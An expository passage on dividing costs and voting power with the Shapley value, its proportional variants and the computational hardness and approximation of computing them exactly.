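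Compared with the proportional rule, the Shapley value can favour either the smaller or the larger member, depending on the function u. For sizes 2 and 1, the proportional rule gives the larger member 66.7% whatever the function. Its Shapley share is 62.0% if u is the square root of x, 67.6% if u is x to the power 1.5, and 63.0% if u is x³. *Allocation inequality in cost sharing problem* (Chen, Hu and Tang, 2020) derives conditions under which one of the two divisions is more equal than the other. It uses the Lorenz order, in which a division is more equal if, for every k, its k smallest shares add up to at least as much as the other's. Some pairs of divisions cannot be ranked this way.

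### Sharing the risk of a portfolio

The variance of an investment portfolio is a quadratic case. Variance measures how widely returns spread around their average, and covariance measures how far two returns move together. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2018), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, treated the assets as players in a game where v(S) is the variance of the combined return of the assets in S. As before, the Shapley value splits each pair term equally, so an asset's share is its own variance plus its covariance with each of the other assets, which equals its covariance with the whole portfolio.

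If every unit invested has the same variance, and every two units have the same covariance, then the variance of a holding is a quadratic function of its size, and the Shapley shares are proportional to the amounts invested. Real assets differ in how they move together, so amounts invested are usually a poor guide to risk. A Shapley share can even be negative. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give the example of two assets where the second always moves twice as far as the first in the opposite direction. If the first has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 4 and the pair has a variance of 1. The Shapley shares are −1 and 2, and the first is negative because that asset cancels part of the second's risk. Shares in proportion to stand-alone variance would be 0.2 and 0.8, which gives the first asset a positive share of the risk even though it reduces the total.

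The simple formula depends on measuring risk by variance. Many investors prefer the standard deviation, the square root of variance, because it is in the same units as the return. For three independent assets with variances of 1, 4 and 9, the Shapley shares of the variance are 7%, 29% and 64%, while those of the standard deviation are about 12%, 31% and 57%. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues found that the Shapley shares of the standard deviation are much harder to compute in general.

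### Very many small members

The rules also converge if u is smooth and there are many members, each tiny. Suppose each member joins at a random moment between 0 and 1. With enough members, chance differences cancel out, and about a fraction t of the total size W has arrived by moment t. A member of size w that joins at moment t adds roughly w times the slope of u at tW. Since the member is equally likely to join at any moment, its Shapley share is w times the average slope of u between 0 and W. That average is u(W)/W whatever the shape of u, so the share is proportional to size.

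In the cubic example, the relative gap between the two rules shrinks quickly as the coalition grows. With one member of size 2 and one of size 1, the larger member's Shapley share is 17 and its proportional share is 18. With ten members of each size, each larger member's Shapley share is 1,790 and its proportional share is 1,800. With a hundred of each, the shares are 179,900 and 180,000.

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory for a continuum of players in a 1974 book. In cost sharing, their result becomes a price per unit, and Sudhölter notes that for a single good this price is the average cost. *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices* derives a price of this kind without game theory, from axioms about only cost functions and the quantities people consume.

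The argument fails if there is a fixed fee, because u then jumps when the first member joins. The Shapley value splits the fee equally among the members who share the truck, however many there are.

### Large voting bodies

In a weighted voting game, u jumps from zero to the full prize at the quota, so the argument from slopes does not apply, but the shares can still be nearly proportional. The members can be drawn as segments along a line in their joining order, each as long as its weight. The member whose segment covers the quota completes the winning group. If the order is random and the quota is far from both ends of the line, the chance that a segment covers the quota is nearly proportional to the segment's length. This fails when the quota is near an end, as in the earlier example where only the full group could win and all the members got equal shares.

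Neyman (1988), in *Weighted Majority Games Have Asymptotic Value*, gives a condition under which Shapley shares are close to weight shares. For any margin of error, there is a number K such that the differences between the two, added up over all members, come to less than that margin whenever the quota and the total weight minus the quota are both more than K times the largest weight. In the three-member prize example, the Shapley shares matched the sizes only after averaging over all the possible quotas. In a large enough body of small members, they come close to the sizes at nearly any single quota.

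The theorem does not cover a body with one dominant member. Suppose one member has a third of the votes, very many tiny members hold the rest, and half of the votes are enough to win. The large member completes the winning group whenever it arrives after a quarter of the others and before three quarters of them, so the Shapley value gives it half of the prize. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) limits such an advantage by proving small constant bounds on the ratio between large members' combined Shapley share and their share of the votes.

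### The proportional Shapley value

Where the two rules disagree, a group can combine them. The most direct way uses the dividends from Shapley's proof, often called Harsanyi dividends after the economist John Harsanyi. The Shapley value splits each group's dividend, the part of its worth left over after the dividends of the smaller groups inside it, equally among the members. The proportional Shapley value splits it in proportion to their stand-alone worths:

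share of i = the sum, over every subset S that contains i, of [ v(i) / the sum of v(j) over the members j of S ] × dividend of S.

In the truck example, A, B and C have dividends of 90, 80 and 70, their stand-alone costs. Each pair saves one fee of 60, so its dividend is −60. The full group has a dividend of +60, because the three pairs together count a saving of 180 when the group really saves only 120. A therefore pays

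90 − 60 × 90/170 − 60 × 90/160 + 60 × 90/240 = 46.99.

B pays 39.76 and C pays 33.25 by the same method. C pays more than the 30 it would pay under the Shapley value, because its low stand-alone cost gives it a smaller share of each saving.

Besner traces the idea to a cost allocation scheme that Gangolly proposed in 1981. In 2016, Besner and, separately, Béal, Ferrières and colleagues in *The proportional Shapley value and an application* turned it into a general rule and gave axioms for it. The rule keeps efficiency and symmetry, and a member that adds exactly its stand-alone worth to every group still gets that amount. In the earlier example where two of three players earn an extra 6 together, the proportional Shapley value gives 4, 4 and 1, so the third player no longer gets a share of a gain it did nothing to produce.

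Myerson's balance condition still holds in a proportional form. If C leaves the truck group, A's charge rises by 11.25, and if A leaves, C's rises by 8.75. Each increase is 12.5% of the stand-alone cost of the member who pays it. Under the Shapley value, both increases would be 10.

Additivity is lost unless the players' stand-alone worths are in the same proportions in all the games being added, so the shares can again depend on how the carrier itemises the bill.

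Besner argues for the proportional Shapley value using the example of three city districts that need a ring road, with sections of 13, 12 and 11 kilometres. The builder charges 100 million per kilometre, with a discount of 100 million on orders of at least 20 kilometres, or 200 million on orders of at least 32. The Shapley value divides the saving of 200 million equally, so the third district pays 1,033.3 million. If that district splits into two, with 5 and 6 kilometres of road, their combined charge falls to 1,016.7 million and each of the other districts pays 8.3 million more, although the road is the same. Under the proportional Shapley value, the third district's total charge is 1,036.9 million whether or not it splits. Splitting leaves the total unchanged only when the separate costs of the two parts add up to the original member's cost, so this result does not cover the truck example,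 where each part would pay its own fixed fee.

Béal and colleagues recommend the proportional Shapley value for farmers who pool land and labour. In their model, a group's output is its share of the land multiplied by a figure that depends on how many people work. Suppose one person working all the land could produce 40 and two could produce 100. If farmer A owns three quarters of the land and farmer B owns the rest, they produce 30 and 10 alone. The Shapley value gives them 60 and 40 when they work together, while the proportional Shapley value gives them 75 and 25, matching their shares of the land. Béal and colleagues find the proportional division more appealing. But the extra 60 depends on both farmers' labour as much as on their land, so if B works as hard as A, B could reasonably object to getting only a quarter of it.

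The proportional Shapley value can also differ from both rules it is meant to combine, even when those two agree. With u(x) = x² and sizes of 2 and 1, the Shapley value and division by size both give 6 and 3. The proportional Shapley value divides the same total of 9 in proportion to the stand-alone worths, which are 4 and 1, and so gives 7.2 and 1.8.

It is no easier to compute than the Shapley value in general. Both use the worth of every subset, and Béal and colleagues' formula, which builds up the shares from those in smaller groups, still requires going through every subset.

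### The proportional division value

Banker's rule, which economists call the proportional division value, divides the whole amount in proportion to members' stand-alone worths. It takes much less computation because it needs only those worths and the total. For two members, it always equals the proportional Shapley value.

Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency*, proved that it is the only rule that meets two conditions. Both concern a change in the worth of the full group while every smaller group's worth stays the same:

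- If the full group's worth is multiplied by some number, every share is multiplied by that number.
- If the full group's worth falls by the sum of the stand-alone worths, each member's share falls by its own stand-alone worth.

The proof is short for the truck example, where the bill is 120 and the stand-alone costs add up to 240. If A's share is s and the bill then falls by 240, to −120, the second condition makes A's share s − 90. The new bill is also the old one multiplied by −1, so the first condition makes A's share −s. Therefore s − 90 = −s, and s is 45.

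The result depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming it. Suppose a sponsor takes 240 off the joint bill but would pay nothing towards separate trucks. People who think the members should share savings equally would reduce each charge by 80. Only someone who already thinks the benefit should be shared in proportion to stand-alone cost would reduce A's charge by 90 and C's by 70.

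Funaki and colleagues accept the criticism that the rule ignores which members complement or replace one another. They defend it as a simple benchmark for cases where the worths of intermediate groups are hard to interpret, expensive to find out or statistically noisy. That is a good practical reason to use the rule, probably a better one than the axioms.

### The proper Shapley value

The third mixture, proposed by N. N. Vorob'ev and Liapounov, splits each dividend in proportion to the members' final shares rather than their stand-alone worths. This requires finding shares that, when used as weights, produce the same shares. A division with this property is called a proper Shapley value. For the truck, the shares are about 46.27, 39.78 and 33.95.

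| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Proportional Shapley value | 46.99 | 39.76 | 33.25 |
| Proper Shapley value | 46.27 | 39.78 | 33.95 |
| Proportional division value | 45 | 40 | 35 |

Van den Brink and colleagues identify a property, which they call affine invariance, that the proper Shapley value shares with the ordinary one. If a division is right for two games, it is also right for their average. The proportional Shapley value lacks this property. In their example, three players face two possible ventures, and the proportional Shapley value gives each player 9 in either venture but gives them 7, 10 and 10 in the average of the two. Players who will toss a coin to choose the venture could therefore get different shares depending on whether they divide the expected gains before the toss or the actual gains after it. Shares of 9, 9 and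 9 are a proper Shapley value for both ventures and for their average.

Van den Brink and colleagues also show how little separates the two rules. Their argument starts with games where only one group of two or more members has a dividend. If the members must share that dividend equally, affine invariance leads to the Shapley value in every game. If they must share it in proportion to their stand-alone worths, affine invariance leads to the proper Shapley value, at least where all the shares are positive.

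Because the weights do not come from stand-alone worths, the rule still applies when nobody can earn anything alone. Van den Brink and colleagues mention queues for a machine as a practical case. But the rule may not give a single answer. In the prize example with a quota of 4, no division with three positive shares reproduces itself. If shares of zero are allowed, under the definition van den Brink and colleagues adopt, there are two solutions. One gives A all 60, and the other gives B and C 30 each and A nothing. The rule offers no way to choose between them, even though A is the only member every winning group needs.

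A proper Shapley value also takes more work to calculate, because after finding the dividend of every group, as for the Shapley value, one must solve a set of equations in which each share depends on all the others. Of the three mixtures, only the proportional division value reduces the calculation, by leaving out the groups whose contributions the Shapley value was designed to count.

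## How hard is it to compute each rule exactly?

The proportional rule takes little arithmetic once the members know the total cost or gain and their own sizes. They add up the sizes, then calculate each share with one division and one multiplication. A group with ten times as many members needs about ten times as much arithmetic.

The Shapley value can take far more computation than proportional shares, because its formula has a term for every subset of players. Some games allow shortcuts. For others, including weighted voting games, a fast exact method would also give fast methods for a huge number of other problems that have no known fast method.

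### When the total is hard to find

Even the proportional rule can be hard to compute exactly if the amount to divide is unknown. Aziz, Cahan and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Proxies for Shapley Allocations of Transport Costs*, worked with a company that delivers consumer goods to nearly 20,000 locations a week in Australia and New Zealand. They wanted to divide the cost of a truck's route among the locations on it, and took that cost to be the length of the shortest tour that leaves the depot, visits every location and returns. Finding this tour is the travelling salesperson problem, which is NP-hard.

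Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, such as the square or the cube. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems hard. For example, a computer can easily check that a given tour is shorter than 100 kilometres. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP.

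A company that has already driven the route can apply the proportional rule to the trip's actual cost without solving the routing problem. The Shapley value also requires the length of the shortest tour for every subset of the locations, which the company still has to compute because the truck never drove those tours.

Aziz and colleagues adapted a standard routing method that finds the shortest paths through small sets of locations and then extends them one stop at a time. The method produces the cost of every subset, so computing the Shapley value takes little extra work. But it still has to go through all the subsets, and 15 locations have 32,767 subsets with at least one member. Dedicated routing software has to solve a separate problem for each one. Aziz and colleagues found exact Shapley values impractical for more than about 15 locations with either approach.

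### Counting the subsets

Each added member doubles the number of subsets, so the calculation can be long even when the worth of each subset is easy to find. Thirty members have 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, subsets, including the empty one. The formula for one member's share has a term for each of the 536,870,912 subsets that do not contain that member. Listing the joining orders, as in the truck example, would take much longer, because 30 members can join in about 2.65 × 10³² orders.

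A computer that processed a billion subsets a second would need about a second for 30 members, 37 years for 60 and 40 trillion years for 100. The arithmetic is easy for a partnership of five or ten firms. The 27 members of the Council of the European Union form about 134 million subsets, which is also manageable.

### How the game is written down

Whether the Shapley value counts as hard to compute depends on how the game is written down. If the input is a full table of the worths of all the subsets, each member's share takes one step, a subtraction and a multiplication, for every two entries in the table. For 30 members, computing all the shares takes 15 steps per entry. The total number of steps is polynomial in the length of the table, so the computation is fast by the usual definition.

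Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, pointed out that there is little to say about difficulty when the input lists every coalition's value, because that input is already exponentially long. The question becomes interesting when a game has a short description. A weighted voting game with 30 members can be described by 31 numbers, the members' sizes and the quota. A billion steps may be reasonable for a table with a billion entries, but it is too many for a list of 31 numbers. In the hardness results for weighted voting games, time is measured relative to the length of the short list.

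The Shapley value can be easy to compute even when a game has a short description. Deng and Papadimitriou's main example is a group of cities that divide the income from a highway network, where a subset of cities earns the income from the roads that connect its members. Describing this game for thirty cities takes at most 435 numbers, one for each pair, and each city's Shapley share is half the income from the roads that connect it to other cities.

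A question that is hard to answer from one description of a game may also be easy to answer from another. Aziz compared descriptions of voting games, including sizes with a quota, and a list of the minimal winning coalitions, which are the winning groups that would lose if any member left. In the prize example with a quota of 4, these are A with B and A with C. The list makes it easy to see whether a member has any power, because a null player appears in none of its groups. But the list can be very long. If 30 members have one vote each and need 16 to win, it contains 145,422,675 groups.

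Even with such a list, computing a member's exact power can be hard. Aziz proved this for the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that counts the subsets a member can turn from losing to winning, without weighting them by joining orders. *Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games* (2014) reports a general result that extends this to the Shapley value. If the Banzhaf index is hard to compute from some type of description, so is the Shapley value, provided the description can accommodate an extra member.

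### A proof of NP-hardness

*NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* (Matsui and Matsui, 1998) gives a short proof that the Shapley value of a weighted voting game is NP-hard to compute. The proof starts from the NP-complete partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers with an even sum, 2M, can be split into two groups that each add up to M.

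The corresponding game has one member for each number in the list, with that number as its size, plus one extra member of size 1. The quota is M + 1.

The new member contributes something only if its single unit turns a losing group into a winning one. The members already there must therefore have a total size of at least M but less than M + 1, which means exactly M because all sizes are whole numbers.

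If no subset of the numbers adds up to M, the new member adds nothing to any coalition, so it is a null player and its Shapley value is zero.

If some subset S adds up to M, then in some joining orders the members of S come first and the new member comes next. The new member completes the winning group in those orders. Its contribution is not negative in any other order, so its Shapley value is above zero.

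The new member's Shapley value is therefore nonzero exactly when the list has an equal split. Building the game takes only a few simple steps, so a fast method for computing Shapley values would also solve the partition problem quickly, by checking whether the new member's value is zero. Since the partition problem is NP-complete, that would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

The numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 add up to 18, so M is 9 and the quota is 10. Two pairs add up to 9, 3 with 6 and 4 with 5. The new member completes the winning group when it arrives right after the two members of one of these pairs. Those two can arrive in 2 orders and the remaining two can follow in 2 orders, which gives 4 orders for each pair and 8 of the 120 orders overall. The new member's Shapley value is therefore 1/15 of the prize. The numbers 2, 3, 5 and 8 also add up to 18, but no subset of them adds up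 to 9, so with these numbers the new member's Shapley value is zero.

| Sizes of the other members | Subsets with a total of 9 | Orders that the new member completes | Its Shapley share of a prize of 60 | Its proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 and 6; 4 and 5 | 8 of 120 | 4 | 3.16 |
| 2, 3, 5, 8 | none | 0 of 120 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proportional rule gives the new member 1/19 of the prize in both cases, without anyone having to look for subsets.

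The proof shows that it is hard even to determine whether a member is a null player, and so whether Shapley's axiom about null players applies to it. The difficulty therefore does not come from calculating a share to many decimal places.

The difficulty also arises with large members, so a group cannot avoid it by ignoring tiny ones. Matsui and Matsui showed this with a second game, which has two large members of sizes 2M + 1 and 2M, along with one member for each number on the list. The quota is 3M + 1, just over half of the total. The largest member has a higher Shapley value than the second largest exactly when some of the other members have a total size of M, because they reach the quota with the largest member but fall one unit short with the second largest. Such members exist exactly when the list has an equal split. With the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6, the large members have sizes 19 and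 18, and the larger one gets 1/15 of the prize more. With 2, 3, 5 and 8, the two get the same amount.

### From finding to counting

In the first game, the new member's Shapley value can also be used to count the partition problem's solutions. Each pair that adds up to 9 contributes 2! × 2!/5!, or 1/30, to that value, so a value of 1/15 means there are two such pairs.

Deng and Papadimitriou used this fact to prove a stronger result, that computing the Shapley value exactly can be as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. They started from lists of m numbers where every subset that adds up to M contains the same number of elements, k. Each of these subsets adds the same amount, k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)!, to the new member's Shapley value. Dividing the value by this amount gives the number of such subsets, and counting them is already as hard as counting the solutions of any problem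 in NP.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it also belongs to #P. Strictly speaking, the #P-complete problem is computing the raw index, the number of joining orders in which a member completes the winning group. This problem belongs to #P because a computer can quickly check any single order by adding up the members' sizes until they reach the quota. Dividing the raw index by n! gives the Shapley value, so the two are equally hard to compute.

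Counting solutions appears to be much harder than finding one. A count shows whether any solutions exist, but finding one may not reveal how many others there are. Seinosuke Toda proved that a fast method for a #P-complete problem would make it possible to quickly solve every problem in NP and in the polynomial hierarchy, a much larger family of problems built on NP.

Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) proved in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* that no member of any weighted voting game has a raw index of 7, so it is impossible to turn every counting problem into a game where a member's raw index equals the number of solutions. A game with at most three members has no more than six orders. With four or more members, those who arrive before and after a given member can always be arranged in an even number of ways, so the raw index is even. In the example above, the raw index is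 8 and must be divided by 4 to get the number of solutions, 2. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra also showed how to build the games so that anyone can recover the number of solutions from the raw index alone, which strengthened Deng and Papadimitriou's result.

### Comparing power in two games

A member may not need its exact Shapley value. An airline choosing between two alliances that weight their members' votes by size may only want to know which would give it more power. A country may have the same question about two proposed voting schemes for the European Union.

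Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra proved that this comparison is complete for the class PP (probabilistic polynomial time). A problem in PP is to decide whether more than half of a set of candidates pass a quick check.

Two copies of the list of joining orders put the comparison in this form. An order in the first copy passes if the member completes the winning group in the first game, and an order in the second copy passes if the member does *not* complete the winning group in the second game. If the member's raw indices in the two games are f and g, then f + (n! − g) of the 2 × n! orders pass, which is more than half exactly when f is greater than g. In the three-member prize example, A completes the winning group in four of the six orders at a quota of 4, and in two at a quota of 6. So 4 + (6 − 2) = 8 of the 12 orders pass, and A has more power at the lower quota.

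This shows that the comparison problem is in PP. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra's main contribution was to show that it is also PP-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard as every other problem in PP. PP includes all of NP, and a fast method for a PP-complete problem would also give a fast method for every problem in #P. In the worst case, therefore, an airline that only wants to know which alliance is better faces essentially the same difficulty as one that wants its exact share in both.

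### Easy costs, hard shares

In the delivery example, the cost of each subset is hard to find. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) studies a cost-sharing problem without that difficulty. Firms in a network, such as a food supply chain, can pay to secure their own operations and to guard against contamination from unsecured partners, or they can accept an expected penalty. Each subset of firms chooses the cheapest combination for its members, assuming that outsiders are unsecured. A standard network algorithm finds this minimum cost in polynomial time.

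The total is therefore easy to find, and so are proportional shares. But Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan proved that no polynomial-time method can compute a given firm's Shapley share unless P = NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They connect the Shapley value to the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

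A network with one assembler and five suppliers shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the assembler can secure its own operations for 2 and guard against the five suppliers for 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, respectively. The suppliers always secure themselves. A group that includes the assembler pays either the assembler's penalty or 2 plus the cost of guarding against the suppliers outside the group, whichever is less.

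When the supplier that costs 1 to guard against joins a group that includes the assembler, it saves the group 1, or nothing if paying the penalty is cheaper anyway. With a penalty of 11, it saves 1 if the guarding costs of the suppliers still outside add up to 8 or less. With a penalty of 12, the limit is 9. Raising the penalty from 11 to 12 therefore changes this supplier's Shapley share only if some of the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 add up to exactly 9. Two pairs do, so its charge falls by 1/30. If the numbers were 2, 3, 5 and 8, its charge would stay the same. Anyone who could compute these shares quickly could therefore solve the partition problem by calculating this supplier's share once at each penalty.

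The threshold here comes from the choice between paying for security and accepting a penalty, so a game can be hard even without voting or an official quota. Connection costs can also be hard to share, although a simple method finds the cheapest network linking a set of members to a source: repeatedly add the cheapest link that does not close a loop. Ando proved that computing the Shapley shares of such a network's cost is #P-hard, a result cited in *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026). *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (2014) also lists hardness results for games in which a group wins if its part of a network can carry a required flow.

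Deng and Papadimitriou thought this kind of difficulty should count against a rule. They saw "something obviously unfair" in a concept of fairness that takes a supercomputer to apply. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan make the more practical point that firms may be unable to carry out an agreement if they cannot work out what it requires. Both objections matter for large networks, where a member could not check its own bill, but they matter little for three towns or five partners, who can list every subset on one page.

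### What the hardness results mean

Matsui and Matsui prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a member of a weighted voting game has a Shapley value above zero, and that computing the value is therefore NP-hard. People sometimes say that the Shapley value itself "is NP-complete", and the title and abstract of Matsui and Matsui's paper use similar wording, but only a yes-or-no problem can be NP-complete, and the Shapley value is a number. *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2024) treats computing it as a function problem, one whose answer is a number, and uses classes such as #P to describe its difficulty. An accurate statement also has to name the type of game, since the shares in Deng and Papadimitriou's highway game take only a few additions.

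These results show that a fast method would have consequences that most computer scientists consider very unlikely, starting with P = NP, but they don't prove that such a method is impossible. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that whether P equals NP is still open and that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, though he firmly believes that the two classes differ.

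The evidence for this belief is indirect. Bill Gasarch gives two main reasons for it in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the same blog, Computational Complexity. Many people have looked for a fast method for an NP-complete problem and failed, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Gasarch finds the second reason more convincing. The first became weaker in 2026, when some of the assumptions based on years of failure to beat the known methods for several other problems turned out to be false.

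One of these was the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It held that a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas requires exponential time. OpenAI published a faster algorithm in October 2026, but *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that it gives nothing new for subset sum. The best methods for subset sum still take roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for n numbers. The partition problem is the special case where the target is half the total, so 60 numbers take about a billion steps. That is easily manageable, but every two extra numbers double the work.

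The #P-hardness results rest on a somewhat safer assumption. A fast method for counting solutions would imply that P = NP, but nobody has shown that P = NP would make counting easy. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. The permanent is #P-complete and, like the Shapley value, involves a sum over all orderings. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof does not rule out a fast method of another kind, because ordinary programs may be able to do more than add and multiply.

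All these results also concern the worst case. They show that no method is fast for every game of a given type unless the assumption fails, but a particular group may still have no trouble. The partition proof relies on numbers with many digits. When sizes are small whole numbers, as votes usually are, a computer can keep track of the possible totals instead of every subset.

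## How far do approximation and special structure remove the difficulty?

Small whole-number sizes are one of several features that let a group compute exact Shapley shares without going through every subset. If a game has no such feature, the group can still estimate the shares from a random sample of joining orders.

### Games with a formula

In Deng and Papadimitriou's highway game, each city's share is half the income from its roads. This follows from Shapley's axioms, because each road is a separate game in which the two cities it connects are interchangeable and every other city is a null player.

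If the roads AB, AC and BC earn 30, 20 and 10, then A gets 25, B gets 20 and C gets 15. A thousand cities have at most 499,500 roads between them, so a computer can find all their shares almost instantly.

A small change to a game can invalidate a simple formula for the Shapley value. In *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*, Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues consider a game in which each member pays c to take part and earns b for every neighbour in the group. A member's share is then b times its number of neighbours, minus c. This formula no longer holds if groups may leave out members who cost more than they bring in. They found a fast exact method for that version only when b is at least three quarters of c.

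The Shapley value also has a simple formula when the cost is a fixed fee F plus a charge of p per unit. Each of n members pays F/n + p × wᵢ, which in the truck example is 20 plus 10 per pallet. Bei and colleagues give a formula for the case where each resource goes to the member who produces the most with it. The same formula divides the cost of a runway among aircraft of different sizes.

### Counting groups by total size

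In a weighted voting game, a member's Shapley share depends on how many groups of each size it can turn from losing to winning by joining. Dynamic programming counts these groups without listing them.

To find the share of member p, let c(k, s) be the number of groups of k other members with a total size of s. At the start there is only the empty group, so c(0, 0) = 1 and every other entry is zero. The other members then enter the count one at a time. When a member of size w enters,

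new c(k, s) = old c(k, s) + old c(k − 1, s − w).

The first term counts the groups without the new member, and the second counts the groups with it. Once everyone except p has entered, p's share of the prize is

the sum over k of [ k! × (n − k − 1)! / n! ] × [ c(k, q − wₚ) + … + c(k, q − 1) ],

where q is the quota. The second bracket counts the groups of k members that lose without p and win with it.

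For A in the prize example, with a quota of 4, the count goes as follows.

| Step | Entries equal to 1 |
|---|---|
| Start | c(0, 0) |
| B enters, size 2 | c(0, 0), c(1, 2) |
| C enters, size 1 | c(0, 0), c(1, 1), c(1, 2), c(2, 3) |

A has size 3, so it is decisive for groups with a total size of 1, 2 or 3. Two such groups have one member and one has two members. A's share is therefore 2 × 1/6 + 1 × 1/3 = 2/3 of the prize, or 40. B and C are each decisive only for the group consisting of A alone, so each gets 1/6 of the prize, or 10.

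This saves no work with three members, but it does when many groups have the same number of members and the same total, because those groups share one entry in the table. For any one state in the US Electoral College, the other 50 voters (49 states and the District of Columbia) form about 1.1 quadrillion groups, but the table needs at most 13,770 entries. Matsui and Matsui report in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* that a program of this kind took a few minutes on a workstation in the 1990s. The largest state had 10.0% of the votes and a Shapley share of 10.8%, while the smallest states each had 0.56% of the votes and a share of 0.54%.

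The method in the survey takes about n²q steps for one member. Later work by Takeaki Uno reduced this to about n²q for all the members together, and in 2025 Kakimura and Terai reduced it further, to about nq log q. They write the table as a polynomial, in which the power of y records the number of members and the power of x records their total size. For A's possible partners, B and C, it is

(1 + yx²)(1 + yx) = 1 + yx + yx² + y²x³.

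The four terms match the four entries in the last row of the table. The fast Fourier transform, a standard method for multiplying long polynomials, builds the product for all n members at once. Dividing this product by 1 + yxʷ removes a member of size w, and is the same as multiplying by the series 1 − yxʷ + y²x²ʷ − … Only about q/w terms matter, because the powers of x in the rest exceed the quota. Members of equal size have equal shares, so each size needs only one division.

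For 1,000 members and a quota of a million, nq log q is about 50 times smaller than n²q. Both figures leave out constant factors and treat each arithmetic operation on very long numbers as a single step. Kakimura and Terai note that counting the extra work would multiply their running time by about n.

The running time of all these methods grows with the size of the quota, not just with its number of digits. A company with 51 shareholders and a quota of 5 billion votes would need a table of about 255 billion entries. Rounding the votes to the nearest million would shrink the table, but it could change which groups win.

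Large sizes are still manageable if members have only a few different ones. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) uses this fact to compute the Banzhaf index. With 50 members of each of two sizes, groups differ only in how many members of each size they contain, which leaves 2,601 combinations. The same method works for the Shapley value, because each combination also gives the number of members in the group, which the Shapley formula uses.

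Very unequal sizes can also help. If every size is larger than all the smaller ones combined, as with 18, 9, 4, 2 and 1, no two groups have the same total, and computing the Banzhaf index takes only about n steps. But Aziz and Paterson proved that the problem becomes NP-hard again if each size only has to exceed the sum of the sizes two or more places below it. Their proof is about deciding whether a member of size 1 is a null player, so it also applies to the Shapley value.

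### Sampling joining orders

For other games, a group can draw joining orders at random and average each member's marginal contributions. The average approaches the member's Shapley share as the number of orders grows. Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used this method for the Electoral College in 1960.

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 shows how many orders are enough. Suppose m independent draws all lie in an interval of length r. The probability that their average differs from its expected value by ε or more is then at most

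2 × exp(−2mε²/r²).

If this is to be no more than δ, then 2mε²/r² must be at least ln(2/δ), and so

m ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Maleki (2015), in *Addressing the computational issues of the Shapley value*, applied this to any game in which the range of a member's marginal contributions is known. In a weighted voting game with a prize of 1, a member contributes either 0 or 1, so r = 1. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Since ln 40 is about 3.689, m must be at least 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 orders.

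The formula does not depend on the number of members, so estimating one member's share takes no more orders for a body with a million voters than for a committee of ten, although each order takes longer to work through. To have 95% confidence in every share at once, the group can divide the 5% chance of failure among its members, which raises the number of orders to 38,104 for 51 members and 52,984 for 1,000.

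Accuracy is expensive, because halving the error takes four times as many orders. An error of 0.001 would take more than 1.8 million.

### Small members

An error of 0.01 is small compared with the whole prize but can be large compared with a member's share. The smallest states in the Electoral College each have a share of 0.0054, so an error of 0.01 is nearly twice their share.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound in such cases, because the contribution of a member that rarely adds anything has a small variance. With 18,445 orders, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.0005 for one of the smallest states, or 10% of its share, and about 0.0023 for the largest, or 2% of its share. Estimating the small state's share to within 5%, with 95% confidence, would take about 280,000 orders.

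In *A linear approximation method for the Shapley value*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2008) examined another method for voting games. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of members, but its percentage errors were larger for members whose sizes were far from the average.

Some shares are too small for any practical sample to detect. If the game from the hardness proof has 30 numbers and one extra member of size 1, and the only equal split is into two sets of 15, the extra member completes the winning group in about one of every 2.4 billion orders. A sample of 18,445 orders would almost certainly put its share at zero. The error in that estimate is far below 0.01, but the estimate does not distinguish the member from a null player.

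Sampling therefore does not contradict the hardness results. A method guaranteed to estimate every share to within, say, 10% of its true value would have to return zero for every null player and no one else, so it would solve the partition problem.

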